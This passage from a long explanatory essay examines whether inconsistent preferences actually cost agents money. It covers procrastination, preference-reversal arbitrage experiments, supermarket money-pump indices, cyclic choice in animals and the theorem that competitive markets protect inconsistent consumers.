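Foresight can also make things worse. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has a coupon to see one of the same four films, now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A present-biased person who doesn't foresee the bias plans to wait for the last film but gives in at the third, because 8 now beats half of 13. Someone with the same bias who foresees it knows they would give in then, so in week 2 they would take the film worth 5 over half of 8. They foresee that too, so in week 1 they take the film worth 3 over half of 5. Even in week 1 they would prefer to wait for the last film, but they know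 they would give in before then.

| How the person chooses | Report: cost of the film missed | Coupon: value of the film seen |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 | 13 |
| Present-biased, doesn't foresee it | 13 | 8 |
| Present-biased, foresees it | 5 | 3 |
| Present-biased, keeps to the plan made in week 1 | 5 | 13 |

The plan-keeper does at least as well as the other two present-biased people in both cases. Some people get a similar result by making it harder to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a workplace scheme that pays part of each salary into a retirement fund, requires a month's notice to leave, and charges a penalty for withdrawals.

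None of this helps the hospital, because neither department's choice affects what the other can do later. The hospital needs someone to compare the two decisions, or a single price for a life that both departments have to use.

### An agent that remembers

Critics object that the money-pump argument assumes an agent without memory. A recruit who remembers starting with the full professorship could refuse to buy it back. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on options it has already passed up.

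Memory could also help the self-torturer, if he refused to move to any setting he liked less than one he had already left. With the preferences just described, he would stop at 300, because he likes 301 less than 0. He wouldn't have to predict anything. But a man who started at 300 with the same preferences and money would move up, although the two men now face identical options.

*Why you must maximize expected utility* gives a reason to object to this. An agent whose choice at 12:01 depends on what it could have chosen at 11:59 may avoid every money pump, but it isn't steering the future in a consistent direction. If its goal is to save as many lives as possible, an option it no longer has shouldn't affect which of the remaining ones it takes. This is a good objection for an agent with such a goal, but it is weaker against the self-torturer, whose difficulty is that his preferences don't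 give him a consistent direction.

A forecast of losses depends less on whether using memory this way is rational than on whether agents do it. Those that do will lose less than the standard argument suggests. *There are no coherence theorems* makes the related criticism that no theorem shows an agent must be coherent to avoid dominated strategies.

Remembering past lapses is a less reliable defence against procrastination. Someone who notices in week 2 that they have broken one plan may realise that they will break the next one too, and so write the report then. By week 3 this realisation comes too late, because waiting seems better even to a person who knows exactly what will happen.

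### Which conditions remain

None of these losses needs an exploiter, but most of them still need some of the other conditions for a money pump.

| Condition | Taxi rides | Self-torturer | Putting off the report | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated chances to choose | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Choices the agent can reverse | Needed | Not needed, and would protect him | Not needed | Not needed |
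| Stable preferences | Needed | Needed | Must change | Not needed |
| Offers that match the preferences | Taxis go everywhere | The dial provides them | The calendar provides them | Not needed |
| A low cost of switching | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

The self-torturer's loss depends on his choices being cumulative and hard to reverse. If he could return to 0 and keep the money, he would do so after collecting $10 million. Making it harder to switch would protect him, the taxi passenger and the procrastinator, but it could worsen the hospital's problem, because money would be harder to move between departments.

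The hospital's mistake needs the fewest conditions, so it is probably the most common. Any organisation that makes many separate spending decisions is likely to make it, unless someone compares them. The loss can be large, but nobody sees it happen, because it consists of things the organisation could have done but didn't.

Procrastination is probably very common too. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that some people foresee their lack of self-control and pay to limit it. They also note that people keep predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow, which suggests that many foresee the problem only partly. Firms can profit by selling to present-biased customers, but these customers would lose something even if no firm exploited them.

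It is harder to say how often small steps cause a loss by themselves. Many everyday choices resemble the self-torturer's, but present bias could explain much of this behaviour. Someone who smokes for 30 years may have thought each time that one more cigarette would make no difference, or may have cared more about the cigarette than about an illness decades away. Their smoking alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

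## How much money has been pumped from people in experiments and purchase data?

Researchers have rarely recorded anyone repeatedly losing money to a preference cycle. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for articles that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books together with transitivity. They found 107, and none described anyone being continually exploited through circular choices among three or more options.

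The search by Arkes and colleagues is weaker evidence than it sounds. Much of the writing on money pumps is philosophy, so many of the 107 articles probably didn't involve an attempt to pump anyone. The search would also miss a study of exploited customers that used neither phrase, and a person who paid to go around a cycle twice and then stopped wouldn't count as continually exploited. Arkes and colleagues also had a stake in the result, since they argue that consistency is a poor general test of rationality and that inconsistent behaviour can even be adaptive. Still, the money pump had been a standard argument for about 60 years by the time of the search, and a striking demonstration on a real person would probably have become famous.

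### A preference reversal in dollars

The evidence about preference reversals, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected, is more direct. Psychologists have used the same kind of pair of gambles since 1971. One gamble offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. On average they are worth almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safer gamble but name a higher price for the riskier one.

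If the prices reflect what people want, a preference reversal is a preference cycle with money as one of the options. In an example from Arkes and colleagues, someone prefers ticket A, the safer one, to ticket B, but says the lowest price they would accept is $3 for A and $5 for B. They therefore prefer A to B, B to $4, and $4 to A, so a trader can take them round the cycle in three trades.

| Step | Trade | Ticket held | Cash |
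|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | None | $2 |
| 1 | Buys B for $5, partly on credit | B | −$3 |
| 2 | Swaps B for A, which they prefer | A | −$3 |
| 3 | Sells A for $3 | None | $0 |

The person has lost $2, the difference between their two prices, and the trader could have made slightly more by charging for the swap.

The first step is the doubtful one, because people often ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Someone who won't sell ticket B for less than $5 may not be willing to pay $5 for it. An experimenter can avoid this problem by making participants buy as well as sell at the prices they state, but an ordinary trader can't force people to do this.

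### What happened when experimenters took the money

Arkes and colleagues reviewed the titles and abstracts of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the principle they violate. Only four tested whether a reversal cost people anything. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran the earliest of these experiments in 1985. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, limited some participants to two arbitrage transactions and set no limit for another group. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tracked the rate of reversals over repeated rounds of arbitrage. Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, tested 54 people over three rounds.

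| Experiment | Reversals before arbitrage | Reversals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien | Already few | No fewer, but each cost 39% less on average |
| Chu and Chu, at most two transactions | 39 | 5 |
| Chu and Chu, no limit | 55 | 1, after three transactions |
| Cherry and colleagues | 33% | About half as many after three rounds, under 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren | Not given in the review | Only 2 of 54 people still reversing after three rounds |

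So experimenters can pump people, but not for long. The figures from Cherry and colleagues suggest roughly how much money is involved. A reversal rate that starts at 33% and halves every three rounds would be about 4% after nine, which fits what they found. If each round offers one chance to reverse, the average participant reverses about 1.4 times in nine rounds. At $2 per reversal, as in the example, that comes to $2.80. Continuing forever would add only about 40 cents.

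The participants may not have changed what they wanted. Cherry and colleagues observed that people stopped reversing by lowering the values they stated. In the example, the person would still choose ticket A but cut the price of ticket B to $3 or less. Perhaps the $5 was a mistake, and losing money made them think harder about it. Or perhaps they had learned that it is safer to name low prices when a trader keeps selling to them at those prices, which would be a less useful lesson elsewhere. But Cherry and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to settings without arbitrage, including hypothetical choices and lotteries over environmental outcomes, so people had probably learned more than how to defend themselves against one trader.

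The person stops paying under either explanation, so a forecast of losses depends less on which one is right than on whether people would learn as quickly when the loss is harder to see. Experiments without arbitrage, which Arkes and colleagues also reviewed, give mixed results. Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals became much rarer over five rounds of an auction. But when Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had people go through six pairs of gambles for real money in 2010, reversals didn't become rarer. In a 2009 experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the riskier gamble but put a higher price on the safer one.

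In an arbitrage round, the participant buys, swaps and sells the same two tickets and ends up with less cash and no ticket, so the loss is very obvious. Customers whose inconsistent purchases are months apart, or who buy from several sellers, don't see their losses as clearly, and some sales practices make the total even harder to see. There were also only four experiments, all small, in a field with more than a thousand articles. People can also reverse their preferences in other ways, for example by ranking two items differently when they judge them side by side than when they judge them separately. Arkes and colleagues knew of no study that had measured what those reversals cost or whether arbitrage would eliminate them.

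The experimenters also created all the conditions an exploiter would need. They chose gambles likely to produce a reversal, held both tickets, knew the participant's prices, and had negligible transaction costs. Their results show how long a pump lasts once it has started, but not how often one would start outside a laboratory.

### A money pump made of groceries

Supermarket records cover much more ordinary behaviour. Nobody has tried to pump money from these shoppers, but economists can calculate how much a trader might have made by doing so.

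The calculation starts from revealed preference, the idea that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less shows a preference for the first. Suppose bread costs $2 and milk $1 in the first week, and the prices are swapped in the second. A shopper buys three loaves and one bottle of milk in the first week, then one loaf and three bottles in the second.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
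|---|---|---|
| 3 loaves, 1 bottle | $7 (bought) | $5 |
| 1 loaf, 3 bottles | $5 | $7 (bought) |

In the first week the shopper chose the bread-heavy basket, though the milk-heavy one was $2 cheaper. In the second week the shopper chose the milk-heavy basket, though the bread-heavy one was cheaper. If the shopper's tastes didn't change in between, these two choices form a preference cycle.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, imagine an arbitrageur who buys each basket at the prices of the week when it was cheap and sells it to the shopper at the prices of the week when it was expensive. The profit is $7 + $7 − $5 − $5 = $4. The shopper spent $14 in all, so the money-pump index, which is the profit as a share of spending, is 29%.

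Basket x costs p·x at prices p. For two periods, the profit is p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁), and it counts as a pump only if the shopper could have afforded each basket when they bought the other. A longer cycle works the same way, with each basket compared with the next one in the cycle.

Echenique and colleagues applied this to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the purchases by brand and divided them into 26 four-week periods. Of the 494 households, 396 made choices that formed at least one cycle. All but one of these had a cycle between just two periods, so looking for longer cycles identified only one more household.

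The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. A trader could not take that much from the typical household every month, because the 6% applies only to periods that form a cycle. The 26 periods make 325 possible pairs, and a household with any violations had about three. Each pair covers two periods, so 6% of the spending comes to about $26. If the three pairs don't overlap, they are worth about $77 over the two years, which is 1.4% of a food bill of roughly $5,500, or about $3 a month.

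Averages can hide a few people who could lose much more. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment with the same title as the original paper, proposed reporting each household's worst and mildest violations. They also had a practical reason, which was that an efficient method can find these two without listing every cycle. A record of 26 periods has about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues could check only those of up to four periods.

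Smeulders (2015) reports in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour* that, among the same 396 households, each household's worst violation averaged 9.4% of the spending involved and its mildest averaged 3.4%. One household's worst violation reached 40%, but half of the households had none above 8%, so large violations occur but are unusual.

### Coupons, guests and changing tastes

Some of these cycles may not be real. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but 14% of the transactions were at a different price, mostly because of coupons. A shopper who seems to have bought the more expensive basket may have had a coupon that made it the cheaper one. The researchers couldn't rule out, for any of the violations they found, that price errors as large as the typical coupon discount had produced it. When they assumed errors only a fifth as large, about 5% of the violations were too big for price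 errors to explain.

Their test is lenient by design, so it doesn't show that the households were consistent. Dunbar (2024), in *Preferences, Monetary Policy and Household Inflation*, also objects that the test assumes a random error added to each price, which implies that some true prices could be negative.

Random choice is a poor explanation for the violations. Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who had the same budgets as the real ones but divided their spending at random. Only three or four of the 494 simulated shoppers violated consistency in each run, compared with 396 of the real ones. Real shoppers may move between favourite brands from month to month, while the simulated ones buy a little of everything and so have similar baskets each time. The simulated shoppers also show that it is possible to pass this test without stable preferences.

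Echenique and colleagues also looked for signs of changing tastes in purchases of ice cream, which people want more in summer. If seasonal tastes caused the violations, the violations between summer and winter should have been the largest. Instead, they averaged 1.5% of spending, less than the 2.2% between winter and spring. The researchers took this as evidence of stable preferences, though they noted that shops tend to lower prices when demand peaks, which could hide a change in taste.

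Dunbar interprets similar data differently, treating the money-pump cost as the price households pay for changing their preferences. He compared each month's purchases with the previous month's, using records from about 11,000 households in two American counties between 2001 and 2011. In an average month, between 30% and 40% of households had a positive money-pump cost. Only 7% of items appeared in the same quantity two months in a row.

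That rate is far higher than the three pairs in 325 from the earlier data, probably partly because Dunbar counts a household whenever the sum is positive, which can happen without a cycle. Suppose a family buys 10 tins of soup at $1 in November and 20 tins at $1.10 in December, because relatives are staying. The formula gives a positive cost of $1, since the family bought more when the price was higher. But the family could have preferred 20 tins to 10 all along. It spent only $10 in November, when 20 tins would have cost $20, so it never chose 10 tins when it could have afforded 20 on what it spent.

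*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) defines a newer measure, the total money pump, which is designed to include such cases. It covers a shopper's whole record at once instead of one cycle at a time. The arbitrageur sells the shopper the baskets in the order the shopper bought them, but acquires the same baskets in whatever order is cheapest. With the bread and milk, the only other order is to switch the two weeks, so the total is again $4. With the soup, it is $1. Because this arbitrageur can use the whole record and doesn't need a preference cycle, the total is at least as large as the amounts the earlier measures find.

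Lanier and colleagues prove that the total also equals the least the shopper can have overpaid, provided that a basket gives the same satisfaction in every period and satisfaction adds up across periods. On those assumptions, the bread-and-milk shopper wasted at least $4, because buying the same two baskets in the opposite order would have given the same satisfaction for $10. The soup family doesn't meet the first assumption, because a full house makes soup more valuable in December. Most households have some months like that, so a total money pump calculated from their receipts would partly reflect events such as birthdays, visitors and pay rises.

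### Why nobody collects

Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur "a fictional character". To make $4 from the bread-and-milk shopper, a trader would need to start with two spare loaves. In the first week, the trader would buy one loaf and three bottles for $5 and sell the shopper three loaves and one bottle for $7, leaving two bottles of milk. In the second week, the trader would buy three loaves and one bottle for $5 and sell the shopper one loaf and three bottles for $7, leaving two loaves again. The trader would have to store the milk for a week, know in advance what the shopper will want, and persuade them to buy from a stranger at the supermarket's full price.

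Lanier and colleagues show that in the long run, the trader can rely on knowing how often each set of prices occurs and how often the shopper buys each basket. The trader doesn't have to predict the order of either, but still has to hold stock and deal at shelf prices.

The whole $4 comes from selling two loaves at $2 each and replacing them at $1, and from buying two bottles of milk at $1 each and selling them at $2. A trader who could store goods for free and sell them at shelf prices wouldn't need an inconsistent customer, and could make the same profit on the milk from a perfectly consistent one. In practice, storage, spoilage and delivery costs would easily use up the $3 a month available from the average inconsistent household.

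The shopper also pays $14 whether or not the trader exists, and without the trader all of it goes to the supermarket. The $4 is therefore a saving the shopper missed, if they didn't mind which basket they had in which week. It resembles the hospital pumping itself more than the recruit paying the dean. The index is best read as an upper limit on what a trader could have made from the observed violation at the observed prices. A researcher who finds the violation in the records can't collect even that, because the shop has since changed the prices the trades depend on.

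*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers with an experiment on the same people. In the experiment, each person divided tokens between two accounts 22 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. Only 28% made perfectly consistent choices in the experiment, and 15.5% did in the supermarket. People who were more consistent in one setting were no more consistent in the other, so a trader would have trouble using the experiment to choose which customers' future purchases to exploit.

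Shoppers' past consistency was also a weak predictor of their later consistency. Chen and colleagues split four years of records for 938 customers into two pairs of years, and found that consistency in one pair had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 with consistency in the other. The correlations rose when the researchers made stronger assumptions about people's tastes, so shoppers may have more stable habits than the basic measure detects. Supermarket choices were also noisier than choices in the experiment. A statistical test could tell 77% of people's choices in the experiment from random ones, but only 23% of their choices of meat and vegetables. Such noise produces many cycles in the records, but a trader can't plan around a cycle that the shopper is unlikely to repeat.

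## Why might exploitable cycles be rare outside markets?

Wild animals, and people dealing with their families or colleagues, seldom meet anyone who offers to exchange one thing for another for a fee, whereas a supermarket sells the same goods every week at posted prices. Turocy (2005) argues in *A Stronger Case for Transitive Preferences* that a procedure that chooses in circles would therefore rarely be exploited in nature. The right series of offers is unlikely to arise by chance, and anyone trying to create it would first have to discover the cycle.

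Arkes and colleagues cite the philosopher Isaac Levi, who considered money pumps highly implausible, and the psychologist Lola Lopes, who called money-pump arguments "logical bogeymen".

The argument that exploitable cycles are rare outside markets depends on three claims: agents use up what they get instead of trading it back, offers don't arrive in the order of the cycle, and nobody else sees enough of an agent's choices to profit from the pattern. Each claim is often true but has exceptions.

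### Eating, moving and being watched

An animal can't exchange a berry it has eaten for a seed, but it doesn't use up the places where it shelters and breeds, and it can often return to a place where it has fed. If it preferred the second of three feeding grounds to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, it could walk from one to the next all day, using energy on each trip much as the taxi passenger spends money on every ride.

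Outside markets, the order of offers depends on things like the weather and the movements of other animals, not on anyone's preferences. Random offers can still complete a cycle if there are enough of them, and some animals get many. Bateson (2002) describes the rufous hummingbird, which weighs 3.5 grams and feeds every 10 to 15 minutes from dawn to dusk. In a 15-hour day, it feeds 60 to 90 times. A few poor choices could leave it without enough energy to survive a cold night, so a hummingbird whose preference cycle wastes energy might die before learning from it.

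The claim about observers is the most convincing of the three. With ten foods, there are 45 pairs to compare and 120 sets of three. An observer who sees three choices form a cycle learns little, because an animal choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. The observer has to see the same choices several times to distinguish a real preference cycle from chance.

Rivals do watch each other closely. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which male fish of the species *A. burtoni* watched pairs of rivals fight and inferred the rank order from the results. Predators also learn where their prey feed and drink, but they are exploiting habits, which even an animal with perfectly consistent preferences has. A predator waiting at a waterhole has nothing to offer in exchange, and it tries to kill its prey rather than collect a small fee from it.

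People are better placed to exploit each other. In the committee whose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a chair who wants B can hold a vote between A and C, which C wins, and then a vote between C and B, which B wins. A chair who wants A or C can get it by changing the order. The chair needs no money and only two votes, and colleagues often know each other's views well. One person can therefore profit from the group's cycle outside a market, though this doesn't drain the committee of anything.

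### Options that beat each other in a circle

Even a sensible-looking rule can produce a cycle. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) gives an example of a paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. In the example, a fund manager rewards a broker for picking whichever portfolio earns more over the next year, and the portfolios' returns are independent.

| Portfolio | Possible returns | Average return | Which portfolio usually beats it |
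|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 million (probability 2/3) or $1 million (1/3) | $3 million | C, with probability 5/9 |
| B | $3 million for certain | $3 million | A, with probability 2/3 |
| C | $5 million (1/3) or $2 million (2/3) | $3 million | B, with probability 2/3 |

A beats B whenever A returns $4 million, and B beats C whenever C returns $2 million. C beats A with probability 5/9, because it wins whenever it returns $5 million (probability 1/3) and also when it returns $2 million and A returns $1 million (probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). A broker who wants the option more likely to win should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

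The cycle arises because the rule is based on how often one portfolio beats another, not by how much. A usually beats B by $1 million, but when it loses, it loses by $2 million. A rule that compared average returns would rank all three portfolios equally. Steinhaus and Trybula proved that in such a cycle of three independent options, the smallest of the three winning probabilities can't exceed about 61.8%.

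Someone who always wanted to hold the likelier winner of each pair would pay to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. But when options beat each other in a circle like this, someone with no preference cycle can also lose money. Suppose two brokers each bet $90 that their portfolio will do better, and one must choose first. The other can always pick a portfolio that is more likely to win. The first broker's best choice is A, which still loses an average of $10 a round. In nature, an animal's rivals could gain in the same way by adapting to what it does.

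Such circles don't guarantee that people will have cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design 11 sets of three lotteries and had 100 students choose between each pair twice. In one set, 59% of the students chose in a circle the first time and 60% the second time, though only 34% did so both times. The lotteries in this set were:

- £15 with probability 2/3, otherwise £3
- £10 for certain
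- £27 with probability 1/3, otherwise £5

In the other ten sets, the rate ranged from 4% to 35%. People with transitive preferences who make random errors can produce cycles up to 25% of the time, and people whose transitive preferences vary at random can reach about 30%. Only the set with the £27 prize stayed above both limits in both rounds. Even in that set, only 26% of the students repeated the same cycle, and the most common cycle ran in the opposite direction to the one the likelier-winner rule would produce.

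If researchers looking for cycles found a clear one in only one of 11 attempts, offers that arise by chance probably expose one less often. But a person faces far more than 11 sets of options in a lifetime.

### Could choosing in circles pay?

If preference cycles brought some benefit, natural selection might keep them despite occasional losses. Turocy tests this with a model in which an agent repeatedly encounters a random pair of goods and can take one. The agent wants to consume the goods in fixed proportions over the long run.

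Suppose an animal chooses between two of three foods at a time, encounters each pair equally often, and wants equal amounts of each food. It could choose cyclically, taking food 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. It could also get the same diet by ranking the foods 1, 2, 3 half the time and 3, 2, 1 the other half. Turocy proves that mixing consistent rankings in this way can produce any diet that cyclic choices can. In this model, cycles have no benefit, so natural selection would act against them even if they were rarely exploited.

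The model leaves out hunger and danger, and the animal can't use what it meets today to predict what it will meet tomorrow. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer added these considerations in a 2007 model, which Arkes and colleagues describe. An animal can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit per period, and dies if it runs out. It chooses between patches where it may find two units of food.

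| Patch | Chance of finding food | Average gain per period, after living costs | Chance of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | None |
| B | 55% | 0.1 units | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 0.5 units | 1 in 100,000 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. This makes sense if it expects to keep facing the same pair of patches. C is as safe as B and has more food. An animal choosing between A and C can stay in A, which has no predators, because it can refill quickly in C if its reserves run low. Refilling takes longer in B, so an animal choosing between A and B has to start building up its reserves sooner.

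McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found that cycles can also arise when options disappear or return. Suppose a bird has 20 minutes to feed. A nut takes all 20 minutes and provides 20 units of energy, a grub takes 10 minutes and provides 16 units, and a helping of berries takes 5 minutes and provides 7 units. The nut and the grub will be gone unless the bird takes them now, but the berries will still be available later.

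| What the bird finds | Best plan | Energy from the best plan | Energy from the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut and berries | Eat berries four times | 28 | 20 |
| Berries and grub | Eat the grub, then berries twice | 30 | 28 |
| Grub and nut | Eat the nut | 20 | 16 |

The bird takes the berries over the nut, the grub over the berries, and the nut over the grub. Each time, it gets as much energy as it can. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies the same reasoning to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Houses take different amounts of time to renovate, so the better choice between two of them can depend on whether a third is for sale.

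These animals do better by choosing in a circle, but a trader couldn't exploit their cycles without deceiving them. The bird's ranking of whole feeding plans by the energy they provide is transitive. An exploiter could show the bird a berry bush, charge it for giving up the nut, and then remove the bush. But the bird would lose because it wrongly expected the bush to stay, not because its preferences were circular. The models therefore show that some apparent cycles are useful, but not that exploitable ones are.

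Animals are most likely to be wrong about the future when their surroundings have changed. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules may work well where they evolved, but some may do very badly in a new environment such as a laboratory. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found that starlings preferred an option that gave food less often if a signal straight after their choice showed whether food was coming, even though they couldn't use the information. In the wild, a predator that learns early that its prey will escape can abandon the chase. The starlings lost food because of a preference that is useful elsewhere, without being led around a cycle.

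### Rules that occasionally go in circles

Arkes and colleagues argue more generally that useful rules can lead to incoherent choices. Suppose an animal picks whichever of two spots has more food, unless the other is noticeably safer. Three spots contain one, two and three pieces of food, and each is slightly more dangerous than the one before. The animal chooses two pieces over one, and three over two, because it can't tell the difference in danger. But it can tell that the third spot is more dangerous than the first, so it chooses one piece over three.

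A rule like this is quick because it avoids weighing food against danger every time. It may also rarely go wrong. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of rules that choose by the most important difference between options and ignore the rest. Across 51 environments, 90% to 97% of comparisons met conditions that guarantee such a rule gives the same answer as one that weighs everything.

The speed of such a rule doesn't make the cycle useful, though, because an animal could also choose quickly by giving each spot a rough score and picking the higher one, and fixed scores can't produce a cycle. Arkes and colleagues know of only one experiment in which inconsistent people did better. Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 problems in 2011, and those who violated expected-utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average. But the experiment didn't test for preference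 cycles, so it provides little evidence about whether they are beneficial.

### Have the costly cycles already gone?

Money pumps may be rare because few agents try to exploit others' preference cycles, or because agents with harmful cycles have learned to avoid them or died out. In the second case, the rarity of money pumps would be little reassurance for an agent that hasn't been through the same learning or selection.

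Natural selection can remove harmful cycles without any exploiter, as the hummingbird's narrow margin for error suggests. But selection doesn't always lead to improvement. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes yeast infected with a "killer" virus, in which viruses competed within cells while the cells competed with one another. Selection at both levels eventually produced yeast less fit than its ancestors. Like the self-torturer, the population ended up worse off through a series of steps that each offered some advantage.

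Such reversals may be unusual. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment with Escherichia coli* cites hundreds of competitions between 21 samples from one evolving population of bacteria. The competitions showed no significant departure from transitivity.

Selection can remove a tendency to choose in circles only if individuals differ in that tendency, pass it on to their offspring, and have fewer offspring because of it. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues give these as the general conditions for useful traits to evolve in *The roots of rationality*. A tendency that barely reduces the number of offspring could therefore survive indefinitely. Learning is similarly limited, because people can correct only the losses they notice, and few losses are as obvious as those in the arbitrage experiments.

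Many animals choose consistently. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* lists evidence of transitive choice in primates, birds, fish, bees and even slime moulds. It also describes male fruit flies choosing between females from ten inbred strains. The males' choices ranked the strains without any cycles, which would have had about a one in ten million chance of happening if each of the 45 comparisons had been a coin toss. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues found in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017) that these preferences also help males have as many offspring as possible.

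This fits the idea that selection removed harmful cycles but doesn't prove it. Selection may instead have favoured males that recognised fertile females, which would have produced a consistent ranking as a by-product, so there may never have been any cycles to remove.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations for why exploited cycles are rare make different predictions about where cycles should appear.

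| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Cycles are harmless because nobody exploits them | Cycles are as common in important, familiar choices as in other choices |
| Agents have shed the costly cycles | Cycles are rare in important, familiar choices and more common elsewhere |
| Apparent cycles are sensible responses to circumstances | Cycles disappear when researchers control for hunger and for what the animal expects |

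Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungry. One monkey, Ada, made circular choices among several sets of foods when she was full. She may have cared less then about which food she got, and if so, she could lose very little from these cycles.

The nematode worm *C. elegans* chooses consistently between bacterial foods but can be inconsistent about smells. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* traces these violations of transitivity to the way one smell changes a nerve cell's response to another. Perhaps natural selection made the worms consistent about food because mistakes about food are more harmful. But the food and smell experiments tested the worms in different ways,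 so the comparison is only suggestive.

Other apparent cycles may result from how the experiments are run. *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004) summarises research by Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, who suggest that some experiments unintentionally leave animals in a different physical state for each choice. A bird that is hungrier in one test than in another may choose differently without being inconsistent.

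A better test would be to breed worms for many generations in two environments, one where choosing in a circle wastes food and one where it does no harm. If cycles became rarer only in the first, the likely reason would be selection against wasting food. Researchers would also need to follow wild animals to learn whether cycles matter outside the laboratory. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, which studies a different kind of inconsistent choice, leaves open whether such biases operate in wild populations and how much they affect survival and reproduction.

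## Does competition between traders protect inconsistent consumers?

Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer in a competitive economy takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. They call such a money pump a Dutch book. The result holds even if preferences change from one day to the next and the consumer doesn't foresee the change. Consumers have this protection even though markets seem well suited to money pumps, since they offer the same goods every day, let people sell things back unused, and reward anyone who spots a customer willing to overpay.

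Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who wrongly thinks that eating an apple will save their life, and so values one at $10 million. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if they think that only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge them more.

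### One trader or many

Laibson works through an example with two rounds of trading. Put in dollars, a consumer has $300 to spend on Monday, $200 on Tuesday and $100 on Wednesday, and can move money between days only by dealing with a trader. The trader can move money between days for free. The consumer has present bias and counts the satisfaction of all later days at half:

- On Monday they want to maximise ln(Monday) + ½ ln(Tuesday) + ½ ln(Wednesday).
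- On Tuesday they want to maximise ln(Tuesday) + ½ ln(Wednesday).

With these formulas, the consumer divides money in proportion to the weights. On Monday they want to spend equal amounts on Tuesday and Wednesday, but by Tuesday they want to spend twice as much that day as on Wednesday. They don't foresee this change.

Suppose there is only one trader. On Monday the trader offers payments of $291, $146 and $146 over the three days in place of the original $300, $200 and $100. The two schedules are equally good by Monday's formula, so an extra cent would persuade the consumer to accept, and the trader keeps about $17. On Tuesday the trader offers $184 and $92 in place of the two remaining payments of $146. The consumer now wants more money that day and accepts again, and the trader keeps another $16.

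| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $300, $200, $100 | $300, $200, $100 |
| After Monday's trade | $291, $146, $146 | $300, $150, $150 |
| After Tuesday's trade | $291, $184, $92 | $300, $200, $100 |
| Total spent | $567 | $600 |

A single trader can leave the consumer with less to spend on each day, which is a dominated outcome. If several traders compete, a rival can offer slightly better terms and still make a profit, and another can undercut that rival. This continues until a dollar on one day buys a dollar on any other. The consumer still changes their mind, but Tuesday's trade now undoes Monday's and they lose nothing.

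Self-knowledge would also have protected this consumer. Someone who knows on Monday that they will split the remaining money two to one on Tuesday gains nothing from an equal split, because they won't keep to it. Laibson shows that even a single trader then can't make a profitable offer, and the consumer keeps the original $300, $200 and $100.

### The idea behind the theorem

The general argument rests on adding up what the consumer's holdings are worth at market prices.

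1. Everyone faces the same prices, so each trade exchanges one set of goods for another of equal value.
2. The consumer always wants more of something, so they don't leave any of their wealth unspent.
3. What they finally consume is therefore worth exactly as much as what they started with, however many times they changed their mind on the way.
4. A money pump would leave them with less of at least one good and no more of any other. That would be worth less at any positive prices, which contradicts step 3.

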